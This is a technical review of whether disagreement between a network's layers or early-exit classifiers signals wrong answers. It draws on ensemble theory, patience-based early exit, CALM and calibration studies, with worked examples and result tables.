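*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) uses disagreement to choose which question a learner should ask next. In its simplest example, a teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and tells the learner whether each number it asks about is too high or too low. Suppose the answers so far place the secret between 0.4 and 0.6, and each committee member guesses a random number in that interval. All members correctly agree that 0.3 is too low, but they split evenly on whether 0.5 is too low, because the earlier answers don't settle it. The teacher's answer about 0.5 gives one bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no answer can give.

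In this game, disagreement also equals the risk of error. Given the data, the secret number is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, just like a member's guess. For a question about 0.42, a tenth of the interval lies below 0.42 and nine-tenths above. Two random members therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, and a random member disagrees with the teacher equally often. This holds only if the model can represent the target exactly and each member is a random pick from all the settings that fit the data.

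Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact relation for committees that predict numbers. If $m$ members predict $v_1,\dots,v_m$, their average is $\bar v$ and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar v-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (v_i-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (v_i-\bar v)^2$$

When a committee averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose three members predict 4, 6 and 8, and the true value is 7. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67. The variance of their predictions is 2.67. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of the committee's prediction of 6.

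We can compute the spread without knowing the true value. Since the left-hand side can't be negative, the average member error is at least as large as the spread. A wide spread therefore means that the members have large errors on average, but a narrow spread doesn't mean that their errors are small. If all three members predict 6 and the true value is 9, the spread is zero and the squared error is 9. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that members with a strong shared bias will agree even on inputs far from their training data.

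The guarantee also applies to the average member's error, but a transformer outputs only its last layer's prediction. If three layers predicted 2, 4 and 6 in turn and the truth was 6, the spread would be 2.67, but the last layer would be correct and all the error would be in the earlier layers.

The relation holds for squared error and a plain average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss of language models. The cross-entropy version requires the committee to combine its members' probabilities by a normalised geometric mean, which amounts to averaging their logits. The paper also proves that no such formula can exist for answers that are simply right or wrong, because the effect of disagreement always depends on the true answer. Suppose three members vote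 A, A and B. Their disagreement is the same whichever answer is right, but taking the majority vote lowers the error from a member average of 1/3 to 0 if A is right, and raises it from 2/3 to 1 if B is right.

A later result comes closer to what the proposal needs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed. Two networks that each have a 20% error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the average test error was 33.7% and the disagreement rate was 30.7% when only the initial weights differed. For other pairs, which differed only in their training images, the figures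 were 34.1% and 35.4%.

If an ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two of its networks disagree must equal their error rate, on average over training runs. The proof is short for two classes. Take all the images for which 80% of the networks choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog". Two random networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Calibration means that 80 in every 100 of these images really show cats. A random network is wrong on 20% of the 80 cats and 80% of the 20 dogs, which is 16 errors each, so its error rate is also 32%.

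Disagreement matches the error rate across the 100 images as a group, but not on any single image. It is 32% on every image, while the error rate is 20% on each cat and 80% on each dog. A user who sees only the disagreement can't tell which error rate applies to a given image.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid. They also trained 25 image classifiers and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, both on familiar images and on a shifted set. The error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, so the empirical pattern seems more reliable than the explanation for it.

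The proof assumes that the two predictions are independent once the input is fixed and that both come from the same distribution. Layers satisfy neither assumption. As Jiang and colleagues remark, the theorem also covers a single calibrated network, without a committee, if one draws two answers at random from its output probabilities. The chance that those answers differ is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. In the six-layer example, questions X and Y end with the same probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, so this chance is 0.34 for both. The calculation uses only the final layer, so the theorem supports final-layer confidence at least as well as it supports layer disagreement.

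### How layers differ from committee members

The standard modern committee is the *deep ensemble*. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) describes it as several networks of the same architecture, trained independently from different random seeds. Each network computes its answer from the raw input, without using the others' outputs. A transformer's layers are all trained in a single run, and each layer takes the previous layer's output vector as its input.

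A simplified calculation shows roughly how much overlap this creates. Suppose the residual stream starts at zero and each of 32 layers adds an independent random update of the same size. The vectors after layers 30 and 31 would have a correlation of $\sqrt{30/31}$, or 0.98, and even those after layers 16 and 32 would have a correlation of 0.71. Averaging all 32 readings, after scaling them to the same size, would cancel only about as much noise as averaging one and a half independent readings. Real updates are not independent or equal in size, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but it is clearly below 32.

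Exit classifiers have the same problem. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers*, set out to treat them as an ensemble and wrote down how much $l$ classifiers can jointly reveal about the right answer $Y$:

$$I(X_{1:l};Y)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{l} I(X_i;Y)\;-\;\sum_{i=2}^{l} I(X_i;X_{1:i-1})$$

Here $X_i$ is the output of classifier $i$, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another. The first sum increases as each classifier becomes more informative, and the second subtracts whatever it shares with the classifiers before it, so an exact copy of an earlier classifier adds nothing. The team found that previous early-exit methods had trained only for the first sum. They also found that neighbouring layers gave the most similar predictions, and that their hidden vectors grew more alike during training.

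They added a penalty that pushes each classifier away from the most similar earlier one. This may improve the vote, but it makes disagreement harder to use as a warning, because the penalty itself causes some of the disagreement.

Layers also differ greatly in skill. An early layer that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will disagree with the final layer half the time, whether the final answer is right or wrong. Weak members raise disagreement in real ensembles too. When Wood and colleagues compared an ensemble of small networks with an ensemble of larger ones at reading handwritten digits, the small networks disagreed more and their ensemble did worse.

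Layers also differ from jurors because they run in sequence. A juror may dissent because he noticed something the others missed, but a transformer's later layers take the earlier layers' vectors as input, so any evidence for an early answer was available when the model dropped it. The early answer can add to the final one only where later layers discarded something useful. Cases of overthinking show that this does happen, but disagreement from an early layer is still weaker evidence than independent disagreement.

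Members of an ensemble can build on each other. In *boosting*, each new classifier concentrates on the examples its predecessors got wrong. Wood and colleagues found that adding members to an ordinary ensemble changed only the benefit from diversity, while in boosting it also changed the members' bias and variance. Because boosted members specialise, a difference between two of them may reflect their specialisations rather than uncertainty about the answer.

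Layers differ most seriously from a committee of separately trained networks when a mistake begins early. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia because layer 4 of 32 adds a component that favours "Sydney". If no later layer subtracts that component, it is present in every reading from layer 4 on, and the readings from the 28 later layers give the same answer. Internal consistency is close to 1, prediction depth is 4, and the divergence from the final layer is small. All three measures make the answer look reliable, although the later layers agree only because they carry the same mistake forward. Separately trained networks can also share a mistake if they all learned from the same misleading text, but each has to learn it separately, and some may not.

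### The patience theorem and its hidden assumption

One theorem applies committee reasoning directly to layers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, introduced the patience count as a rule for early exit. Their theorem gives a condition under which the rule makes the model *more accurate* as well as faster. It covers questions with two possible answers. There are $n$ exit classifiers, each with error rate $q$, the final classifier has error rate $p$, and $t$ is the patience. Early exit improves accuracy if

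$$n-t<\left(\frac{1}{2q}\right)^{t}\frac{p}{q}-p$$

Their example is a 12-layer model with exit classifiers that err 20% of the time and a final classifier that errs 10% of the time. The condition holds with a patience of 4, where the left side is 8 and the right side is 19.4, but fails with a patience of 3, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 7.7.

The proof starts from the fact that only inputs that exit early matter, since all others go to the final classifier anyway. Exit helps if fewer than a share $p$ of those inputs leave with a wrong answer. To exit with patience $t$, an input needs $t+1$ equal answers in a row. The first $t+1$ classifiers are all right or all wrong with probability $(1-q)^{t+1}+q^{t+1}$, which is never less than $(1/2)^t$. That gives a minimum for how many inputs exit. For a wrong exit, a run of $t+1$ errors has to start either at the first classifier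 or just after a correct answer at one of the next $n-t-1$ positions. So it is enough if

$$q^{t+1}+(n-t-1)(1-q)\,q^{t+1}<\left(\tfrac12\right)^{t}p$$

The theorem is a simplified form of this inequality. (The appendix ends with $-q$ where the theorem has $-p$, which makes no difference to the example.) With a patience of 3, the theorem's condition fails only because the simplification is too crude. The longer inequality still holds, at 0.0118 against 0.0125, so early exit would still help under the same assumptions.

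Those assumptions are the main problem with the proof. The term $q^{t+1}$ comes from multiplying error rates, which is valid only if the classifiers err independently, a condition Zhou and colleagues never state. The proof also assumes that the final classifier is wrong on a share $p$ of the inputs that exit early, as if these were no easier than the rest. Assuming independence is very generous, because it implies that if the first five classifiers agree, they are all wrong only about once in a thousand times (0.2⁵ against 0.8⁵), although each alone is wrong once in five.

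At the opposite extreme, every exit classifier still has an error rate of 20%, but they all fail on the same inputs. They never disagree, so every input exits as soon as the patience allows. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and a longer patience doesn't help, because the classifiers keep agreeing on the same wrong answer.

The benefit disappears well before that extreme. If the exit classifiers share only half of their errors, they are all wrong on the same 10% of inputs. Those inputs all exit early with the wrong answer, and these errors alone equal the error rate of the full model.

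Zhou and colleagues also simulated classifiers that each had the same independent chance of being right. The best patience was about 3, compared with about 6 for their trained models. They attribute the gap to real classifiers improving with depth. Shared errors would also raise the best patience, because agreement is weaker evidence when classifiers make the same mistakes. The rule still raised accuracy on several tasks, so the errors of real exit classifiers must be somewhere between fully independent and fully shared.

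### Layers as successive drafts

An alternative to the committee view is the *iterative refinement* hypothesis, also called iterative inference, under which the layers are successive drafts of one prediction and each update moves the draft towards a lower loss. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from earlier work on residual networks and compares it to gradient descent, which approaches a solution in many small steps. In the paper's test on English idioms, the loss on the true next word fell almost steadily through the layers of GPT-2 XL, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

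On this view, a difference between layer 10 and layer 30 is a revision, like the difference between an author's first and final drafts, rather than a split vote. The prediction may change in late layers because the question is hard and two candidates are nearly tied, or because the answer depends on an intermediate result that only becomes available late. The model may also be replacing a poor first guess with a better one, as GPT-2 apparently did when it reached "plasma" only in its last layers.

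A small model of refinement shows how much such a change can add to final-layer confidence. Suppose a prediction comes down to two words. Before the first layer, the log-odds are $a$ *against* the eventual answer, perhaps because the other word is more common. Each of $L$ layers then adds the same amount of evidence for it, and the final log-odds are $m$ in its favour. The top answer switches at layer

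$$\ell^{*}=\frac{aL}{a+m}$$

With 32 layers and $a=4$, an answer that ends at log-odds of 12, which is near certainty, takes the lead at layer 8. One that ends at 0.8, a probability of 69%, takes the lead only around layer 27. Answers that take the lead later are therefore less certain, which is consistent with the proposal. But if every question starts from the same $a$, the final margin determines the switching layer, so measuring that layer adds no information beyond the output probabilities.

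The switching layer carries extra information only if the starting points differ. With $a=12$ and the same near certainty at the end, the switch comes at layer 16 instead of 8 because the first guess was stronger. The tuned lens shows that first guesses are mostly very common words, so a late switch may simply mean that the right word is rare. Real updates are uneven, so the path could contain other information, but the formula shows that a link between late changes and errors is not enough to establish that the layers add anything.

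If each layer refines a draft answer, wrong answers should come in two forms. In one, the model runs out of layers before it finishes the draft, so the answer changes late and ends with low confidence. In the other, as in the Sydney example, the early draft is wrong and every later layer strengthens it, so the answer is stable and confident. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty measure does not detect when a model is confidently wrong.

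### What the two pictures predict

If layers act as a committee, they should disagree more when the final answer is wrong. If later layers refine the answers of earlier ones, they can disagree more when the final answer is right. In the table's invented example, an intermediate layer gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and the final layer gets 100 wrong. In the middle column, their errors are independent, as in an ideal committee. The right-hand column shows pure refinement, where later layers correct mistakes and never introduce any.

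| | Independent errors | Later layers only correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers right | 720 | 800 |
| Intermediate wrong, final right | 180 | 100 |
| Intermediate right, final wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Both layers wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Final answer wrong when the layers disagree | 31% | 0% |
| Final answer wrong when the layers agree | 2.7% | 11% |

If the two layers make independent errors, disagreement is a strong warning that the answer may be wrong. If the later layer only corrects the earlier layer's mistakes, every disagreement marks a correct final answer, and all the remaining errors occur where the layers agree. Each layer's accuracy is the same in both cases. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine whether disagreement signals an error or a correct answer, and experiments that find opposite effects need not contradict each other.

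What decides the sign is how often later layers spoil a right answer compared with how often they repair a wrong one. Let $p$ again be the final layer's error rate (below one half) and $q$ the intermediate layer's, and let $c$ be the chance that the intermediate layer is also wrong when the final one is. With two options, disagreement warns of error only if

$$c<\frac{1-p-q}{1-2p}$$

For the layers in the table, the limit is 0.875. The value of $c$ is 0.2 if the layers' errors are independent and 1 if later layers only correct errors. At the limit, later layers spoil one answer in 80 and repair about nine times as many, and disagreement gives no information about whether the final answer is right. The limit is lower for a weaker intermediate layer. If the layer gets half the questions wrong, $c$ must be below 0.5, so very early layers are the most likely to give a reversed signal.

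Other things being equal, layer disagreement should work better as a signal of uncertainty when a question has more possible answers. On a true-or-false question, two layers that are both wrong must agree. With four options, or a whole vocabulary in the case of an open question, they can give different wrong answers, so some errors show up as disagreement.

The committee and draft views also differ on whether the order of the layers matters. In a committee, it doesn't matter which members dissent, and internal consistency likewise counts agreeing layers regardless of their position. If the layers are drafts, three dissenting layers at the start are routine, but three just before the end indicate a late revision. Prediction depth and settling depth fit the draft view better.

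The most important practical difference between the two views is what they predict once final-layer confidence is known. If layers are independent, each adds its own evidence, so disagreement among them should still predict errors among answers that the model gives with equal confidence. Under steady refinement, most of that link should disappear. One could test this by collecting many pairs like X and Y, which have the same final probabilities, and checking whether answers with Y's history are wrong more often.

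## Experiments with trained exit classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras were the first to measure whether later layers spoil more answers than they correct. They used image models, and language-model researchers took up the question a year later.

### Confusion in image networks

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added six exit classifiers to each of four standard convolutional networks, which are image models without a transformer's attention layers. They placed the exits at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of each network's total computation. They tried training only the exits on a frozen network, which left its final predictions unchanged, and training the exits and network together from scratch.

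The main example was a frozen VGG-16 network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. The network classified 59% of the pictures correctly. On another 16%, the final answer was wrong although at least one exit had been right. These cases of overthinking made up about two-fifths of the network's errors, and the share reached about half in other networks and datasets.

A user couldn't correct all of these errors, because choosing the right exit for each picture requires knowing the answer. Disagreement was also common when the final answer was right. The first exit was right on 24% of the pictures, including 3% that the full network got wrong, so both were right on 21%. The full network was right on 59%, which means the first exit was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the pictures that the full network got right.

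Kaya and colleagues combined the exits into a *confusion score*. For each exit, they added up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the final ones, and then summed over the exits:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_k \lvert p_i(k) - p_L(k)\rvert$$

They then subtracted the average score on the training pictures and divided by the standard deviation. If layers 1 to 5 of the earlier six-layer example were exits, the raw score would be 2.26 for question X and 5.10 for question Y, out of a possible 10.

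For VGG-16, the normalised confusion score averaged −0.29 on right answers and 0.71 on wrong ones, a gap of one standard deviation. Only 5.5% of the wrong answers scored lower than the average right answer. The network's top probability separated right from wrong answers less well. It averaged 0.93 on right answers and 0.71 on wrong ones, and 24% of the wrong answers had a higher top probability than the average right answer.

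This comparison may favour the confusion score, because the two cut-offs may produce different numbers of false alarms. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.93 probably reflects many right answers close to 1 and a few much lower ones. If 70% of right answers passed the confidence cut-off but only 55% passed the confusion cut-off, the confusion score would catch more errors partly because it flags more answers, both right and wrong. AUROC avoids this problem because it compares scores at every possible cut-off.

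The score is also biased against confident answers that form late, which can score higher than less confident ones. An exit that spreads its probability evenly over 200 classes is at a distance of 1.79 from a final prediction with a top probability of 0.9, but only 0.79 from one with a top probability of 0.4 (if the rest is spread evenly). Right answers still scored lower on average, so the trained exits must already have been close to the final prediction on many of them. This bias would matter more in a model whose early predictions are mostly close to uniform.

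Disagreement was most useful in a case of deliberate sabotage. Kaya and colleagues examined a version of VGG-16 with a hidden flaw that made it label almost any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. Its accuracy was 92% on ordinary pictures and 12% on pictures with the square. Accuracy on the altered pictures fell late in the network, from 87% at the fourth exit to 76% at the fifth and 38% at the sixth. Stopping at the first exit with a top probability above 0.8 raised accuracy on these pictures to 84%.

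Natural errors were harder to catch with a confidence threshold. When an exit was right but the final answer was wrong, the exit's top probability averaged only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the threshold tended to reject these correct exit answers.

### Waiting for agreement in language models

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues tested their patience rule, which stops the model once its top answer has stayed the same for a set number of layers. They put a classifier after each layer of ALBERT-base, a 12-layer variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, and trained the classifiers and the model together. With a patience of 6, the model ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on the development set of GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, rose from 84.4 to 85.1. On the test set it rose from 80.4 to 80.9.

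The rule worked less well on BERT-base. When it made the model 1.62 times as fast, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and from 92.1% to 92.0% on SST-2, a sentiment task. Zhou and colleagues suspect the rule did worse because BERT's intermediate layers were never connected to an output during pretraining.

These results don't show whether agreement identifies individual errors. On one paraphrase task, the error rate of ALBERT's classifiers rose after layer 10, while the entropy of their predictions kept falling. A rule that often stopped around layer 10 would therefore have improved accuracy on that task even if it had chosen at random which inputs to stop. Testing whether agreement identifies errors would require comparing the error rate of inputs that stopped early with that of inputs that ran to the end, preferably among inputs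 with the same final confidence.

The speed figures also suggest that the classifiers seldom disagreed for long. A patience of 6 allows the first exit at layer 7, and a speed-up of 1.57 times corresponds to an average of about 7.6 layers. The rule was therefore close to a fixed exit at layer 7 or 8. A nine-layer version of ALBERT scored only 81.9, so fewer layers don't explain the improvement. But that version had a single output and no joint training. Joint training can raise accuracy without any exit rule, and in the image experiments it did so by up to 4.5 points.

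A test with deliberately altered text more directly supports using agreement as a safeguard. Zhou and colleagues used TextFooler, a program that replaces words until a classifier makes a mistake. On SNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT classified only 5.5% of inputs correctly under attack. It classified 9.2% correctly with a confidence-based exit and 19.3% with the patience rule. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attacker having to mislead several classifiers at once. The attack still succeeded on most inputs, so the classifiers must share many weaknesses.

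The patience rule requires only that the top answer stay the same. *F-PABEE* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the whole probability distributions of neighbouring exits and stops once they have been similar enough for several layers. The table shows accuracy on MNLI with BERT-base.

| Method | About half the computation saved | About three-quarters saved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input stops at the same layer | 79.6% | 70.0% |
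| Patience rule | 78.9% | 63.9% |
| F-PABEE | 83.9% | 66.9% |

The full model scored 83.1%. F-PABEE scored higher with half the computation, but when most inputs had to exit after about three layers, both agreement rules did worse than a fixed exit. So agreement among very early exits was a poor guide to when the model should stop.

F-PABEE's success isn't evidence for agreement alone, because its score also depends on confidence. Gao and colleagues describe their best measure as similar to Jensen–Shannon divergence. As they write it, however, it reduces to the entropy of the average of the two distributions:

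$$H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) = \mathrm{JSD}(p,q) + \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

If two exits each assign probability 0.5 to both classes, their divergence is 0, but this score is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The score is low only when both exits are confident in the same answer. The three other measures in the experiment also include an entropy term, so its results can't separate the value of agreement from that of confidence.

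### Three signals for generating text

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM) applied early exit to text generation, so that the model can run a different number of layers for each token. The experiments used an 8-layer version of T5, an encoder–decoder model, on news summarization, English-to-French translation and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD). The team trained all the decoder layers jointly.

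The paper compared three signals for deciding when to stop. The first was the margin between the top two probabilities at the current layer. The second was the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors of the current and previous layers, on the assumption that the prediction is final once the vector stops changing. The third was the output of a small classifier trained, with the model frozen, to predict whether the current layer's top token matched the final layer's.

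To compare the signals fairly, the team set each one's threshold so that the output would differ from the full model's by no more than a chosen tolerance, on a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1. The table gives the average number of decoder layers used per token at two tolerances.

| Signal | Summaries: 0.1 / 0.25 | Translation: 0.1 / 0.25 | Questions: 0.1 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two margin | 5.73 / 2.62 | 3.35 / 1.76 | 1.65 / 1.03 |
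| Similarity between layers | 8.00 / 7.97 | 7.68 / 2.84 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 / 4.51 | 5.50 / 2.97 | 2.59 / 1.37 |

The margin needed the fewest layers in every column. Similarity between layers saved almost no layers on summaries, and often did worse than running the same number of layers for every token. On questions it needed only two layers, the minimum possible because it can't be computed before layer 2. Its weakness fits the earlier point that a small change in a hidden vector can change the top token and a large one can leave it the same.

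Using the margin also adds computation, because it requires a full-vocabulary reading at each layer. On summaries at the stricter tolerance, it more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic, even though the model ran 1.41 times as fast. The model was faster because it used fewer layers and did some of the extra arithmetic in parallel.

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) later found a similar pattern when it compared several exit rules on a larger model, T5-large. On summaries of dialogues, the full model scored 48.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. CALM scored 46.7, a rule based on similarity between hidden vectors 43.5, and the patience rule 42.3. CALM ran at 1.70 times the full model's speed, compared with 1.82 for the similarity rule and 1.90 for the patience rule, so part of its advantage may come from running more layers.

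CALM's tolerance comes with a statistical guarantee. Its procedure, called Learn then Test, starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones. At each threshold $\lambda$, it runs the early-exit model on $n$ calibration prompts and measures the average loss $\hat E(\lambda)$, for example the difference from the full model's text. It then calculates how surprising such a low loss would be if the true loss exceeded the tolerance $\delta$. The simplest version of this calculation is

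$$p(\lambda) = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta-\hat E(\lambda))^2}$$

The procedure stops at the first threshold where this value exceeds 0.05 and keeps the one before it. With a tolerance of 0.1, a threshold passes if its measured loss is at most 0.061 on 1,000 prompts, or at most 0.087 on 10,000. If new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, there is at least a 95% chance that the procedure picks a threshold whose true average loss is within the tolerance.

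The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so a particular answer can still be badly wrong. When the loss measures the difference from the full model's text, an early exit that reproduces the full model's mistake has a loss of zero. A second version of the guarantee compares both outputs with reference answers and limits how much error early exit adds.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the exit signal is, because the procedure chooses a strict threshold when the signal is bad. This is why the procedure used all eight layers on summaries when the signal was similarity between layers. The number of layers used is therefore a good measure of how well each signal predicts the full model's output, but not of how well it predicts errors in that output.

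### Treating the exits as an ensemble

In *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm*, Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021) kept all the exits running and used their combined prediction to estimate uncertainty. Their model marks the stretches in recordings of the brain's electrical activity where something else, such as chewing or an eye movement, has disturbed the signal. They averaged the probabilities from five exits, including the final one, and used the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score.

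They compared this with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network several times while randomly switching off parts of it. The exits' average entropy was 0.278 on correct predictions and 0.531 on wrong ones, and dropout's was 0.243 and 0.457. Wrong predictions had about 1.9 times the entropy of correct ones with either method, so the exits separated them about as well as dropout did. The network with exits took 1.1 times as long to run as the plain network, while five dropout runs took 5.2 times as long. The F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 0.840 for the plain network, 0.838 with exits and 0.813 with dropout.

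Qendro and colleagues also treat a higher Brier score on wrong predictions as a good sign. Under the usual definition, this score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so a higher value means that the model was more confidently wrong. They give no uncertainty scores for the plain network, so it is unclear whether its ordinary entropy would have worked as well. The entropy of the exits' average prediction also combines each exit's own entropy with the divergence between exits, so it is unknown how much disagreement contributed.

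Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, included that missing baseline. They used networks small enough for cheap, low-power chips and compared the plain network with a deep ensemble, an early-exit ensemble and their own method, also called QUTE. QUTE uses early exits only during training, to help train several small output blocks at the end of the network. The datasets in the table cover handwritten digits (MNIST), spoken commands and two sets of images.

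| Method | Calibration error: digits | Commands | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | AUROC: digits | Commands | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.416 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.115 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| QUTE | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.282 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

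Calibration error is expected calibration error on ordinary test data, and lower is better. The AUROC figures are for each method's confidence on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted inputs. The early-exit ensemble greatly improved calibration on Tiny ImageNet but made it much worse on digits. It beat the plain network at separating right from wrong answers clearly on digits and by 0.01 on CIFAR-10, but did not beat it on commands.

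Even the gain on digits is hard to interpret. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that AUROCs for error detection aren't directly comparable between models, because each model makes different errors. If an ensemble corrects the easiest mistakes to spot, the remaining ones are harder to detect, so its AUROC may fall even though the ensemble has become more useful.

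That objection also applies, though less strongly, to detecting unfamiliar kinds of input. Ghanathe and Wilton mixed pictures of clothing with the digits and measured how well each model's confidence separated the digits it had classified correctly from the clothing. The clothing was the same for every model, but the correctly classified digits differed somewhat. The plain network's AUROC was 0.07, meaning it was nearly always more confident about the clothing than about the digits. The early-exit ensemble scored 0.85 and the deep ensemble 0.78. The advantage almost disappeared on the other datasets, where the plain network already scored about 0.9.

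Accurate exits can also need a lot of memory. In a small CIFAR-10 network, two simple exits classified only 60% and 71% of the pictures correctly, compared with 84% for the final output. Ghanathe and Wilton had to add layers with 397,000 parameters to make these exits useful in an ensemble, while QUTE's output blocks added 8,200. The early-exit ensemble was 270 kilobytes too large for their smaller chip. On the larger Tiny ImageNet model, the strengthened exits behaved more like ordinary deep networks and became overconfident on badly corrupted pictures. Making exits more accurate can therefore remove some of the variety that an ensemble needs.

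The final exit remains important in such an ensemble. When *TCUQ* (2025), a paper on the same kind of small device, removed it from an early-exit ensemble on CIFAR-10, the F1 score fell from 0.854 to 0.818, and the negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probability on the right class, rose from 0.446 to 0.561. *SQUAD* (2026), which is unrelated to the SQuAD question set, instead takes votes across several early-exit networks, on the grounds that confidence thresholds at single exits are often unreliable.

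### Confident errors at early exits

Bajpai and Hanawal tracked the probability of the true class through the first 12 layers of BERT-large, a 24-layer model, on QNLI, where the model must decide whether a passage answers a question. In the first three layers, this probability was mostly near 0.5. At layer 4, about 12% of the samples had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong class. A system with an exit threshold of 0.7 would misclassify all of these samples that reached layer 4.

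The full model answered 92% of QNLI questions correctly. Even if all of its errors were among those 12%, later layers must have corrected about a third of those questions. In these cases, a confident early exit disagreed with a correct final answer, so a score that treats this disagreement as a warning would give a false alarm.

One method multiplies an exit's top class probability by a learned reliability score between 0 and 1. A single layer of weights, shared by all exits, computes this score from the exit's class probabilities and its position in the network. During training, the loss pushes the score down on examples that the exit gets badly wrong, and a penalty stops it from being low everywhere. The model exits once the product passes a threshold.

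The system adjusts the threshold during use, without needing correct answers. It chooses among ten values between 0.5 and 1 and gradually favours those with the best reward, which is the product minus a penalty for each layer used. On BERT-large, the method ran 1.85 times as fast as the full model and scored higher on all six tasks, including 92.4% on QNLI. On T5-large, it ran 2.10 times as fast, with slightly lower scores on every task.

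QNLI has two classes, so an exit's probabilities amount to a single number, and two answers with the same class and confidence at the same layer always get the same reliability score. The method can learn that a confidence of 0.7 is less reliable at layer 4 than at layer 12, but it can't distinguish a wrong answer at layer 4 from a right one with the same class and confidence. Comparing the prediction with those of other layers might help distinguish them. The method's theoretical limit on risk also assumes that the reliability score is close to the true chance of being right.

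In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that calibrating each exit doesn't solve the problem of when to exit. If no exit, including the last, can classify an image correctly, a well-calibrated exit gives it low confidence, so the network runs every layer and still gets it wrong. Stopping immediately would save computation. Their method therefore takes into account whether a later exit would do better, and gives such inputs a high exit score.

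This rule is good for saving computation, but an uncertainty score should do the opposite. When the network can't classify an input, the user needs a strong warning, but stopping early is best for speed.

Kubaty and colleagues also prove that if every exit gave the true probability of each class for every input, all the exits would be identical. For example, if an ambiguous picture were equally likely to be a cat or a dog, every exit would give each class a probability of 0.5, and the exits would not disagree. Disagreement therefore means that at least one exit is imperfect, but not necessarily that the input is ambiguous.

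### What training the exits changes

The image experiments show that disagreement depends strongly on training. The sixth exit of a Wide ResNet, placed after 90% of the network's computation, classified 54.6% of Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly when Kaya and colleagues froze the network and trained only the exits, and 62.2% when they trained both together. The original network's final accuracy was 60.3%. In ordinary training, an intermediate layer only has to produce output that later layers can use. Joint training also teaches it to support a prediction at its own exit. In a model trained without exits, an intermediate layer may therefore disagree with the final one because it was never trained to support a prediction directly.

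Language models show a similar contrast. In CALM's jointly trained T5, perfectly identifying the first layer that matched the full model's top token would have reduced the average number of layers used on summaries from 8 to 1.5, with almost no loss of quality. By contrast, *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) took every token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, rose from 1.70 to 178, and the output usually started to break down after about eight tokens. The models and tasks differ, so training may not be the only reason for the difference in results. A system that can't fall back on the full network can't correct an early mistake, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

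Freezing the model keeps its own predictions unchanged, but an exit or lens trained on correct labels may still learn things the model has not. Some of the apparent overthinking in frozen networks may therefore come from training the exits, and it might not appear when a lens is applied to an unmodified model.

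## Agreement between layers in right and wrong answers

A lens on an unmodified language model avoids most of that risk, because the lens is not trained on correct labels. A researcher can have the model answer questions, use the lens to read each layer's prediction at the answer, and check whether the layers agree more when the answer is right. Most such studies use one-token answers, such as "True" or "C", so that there is only one position to read.

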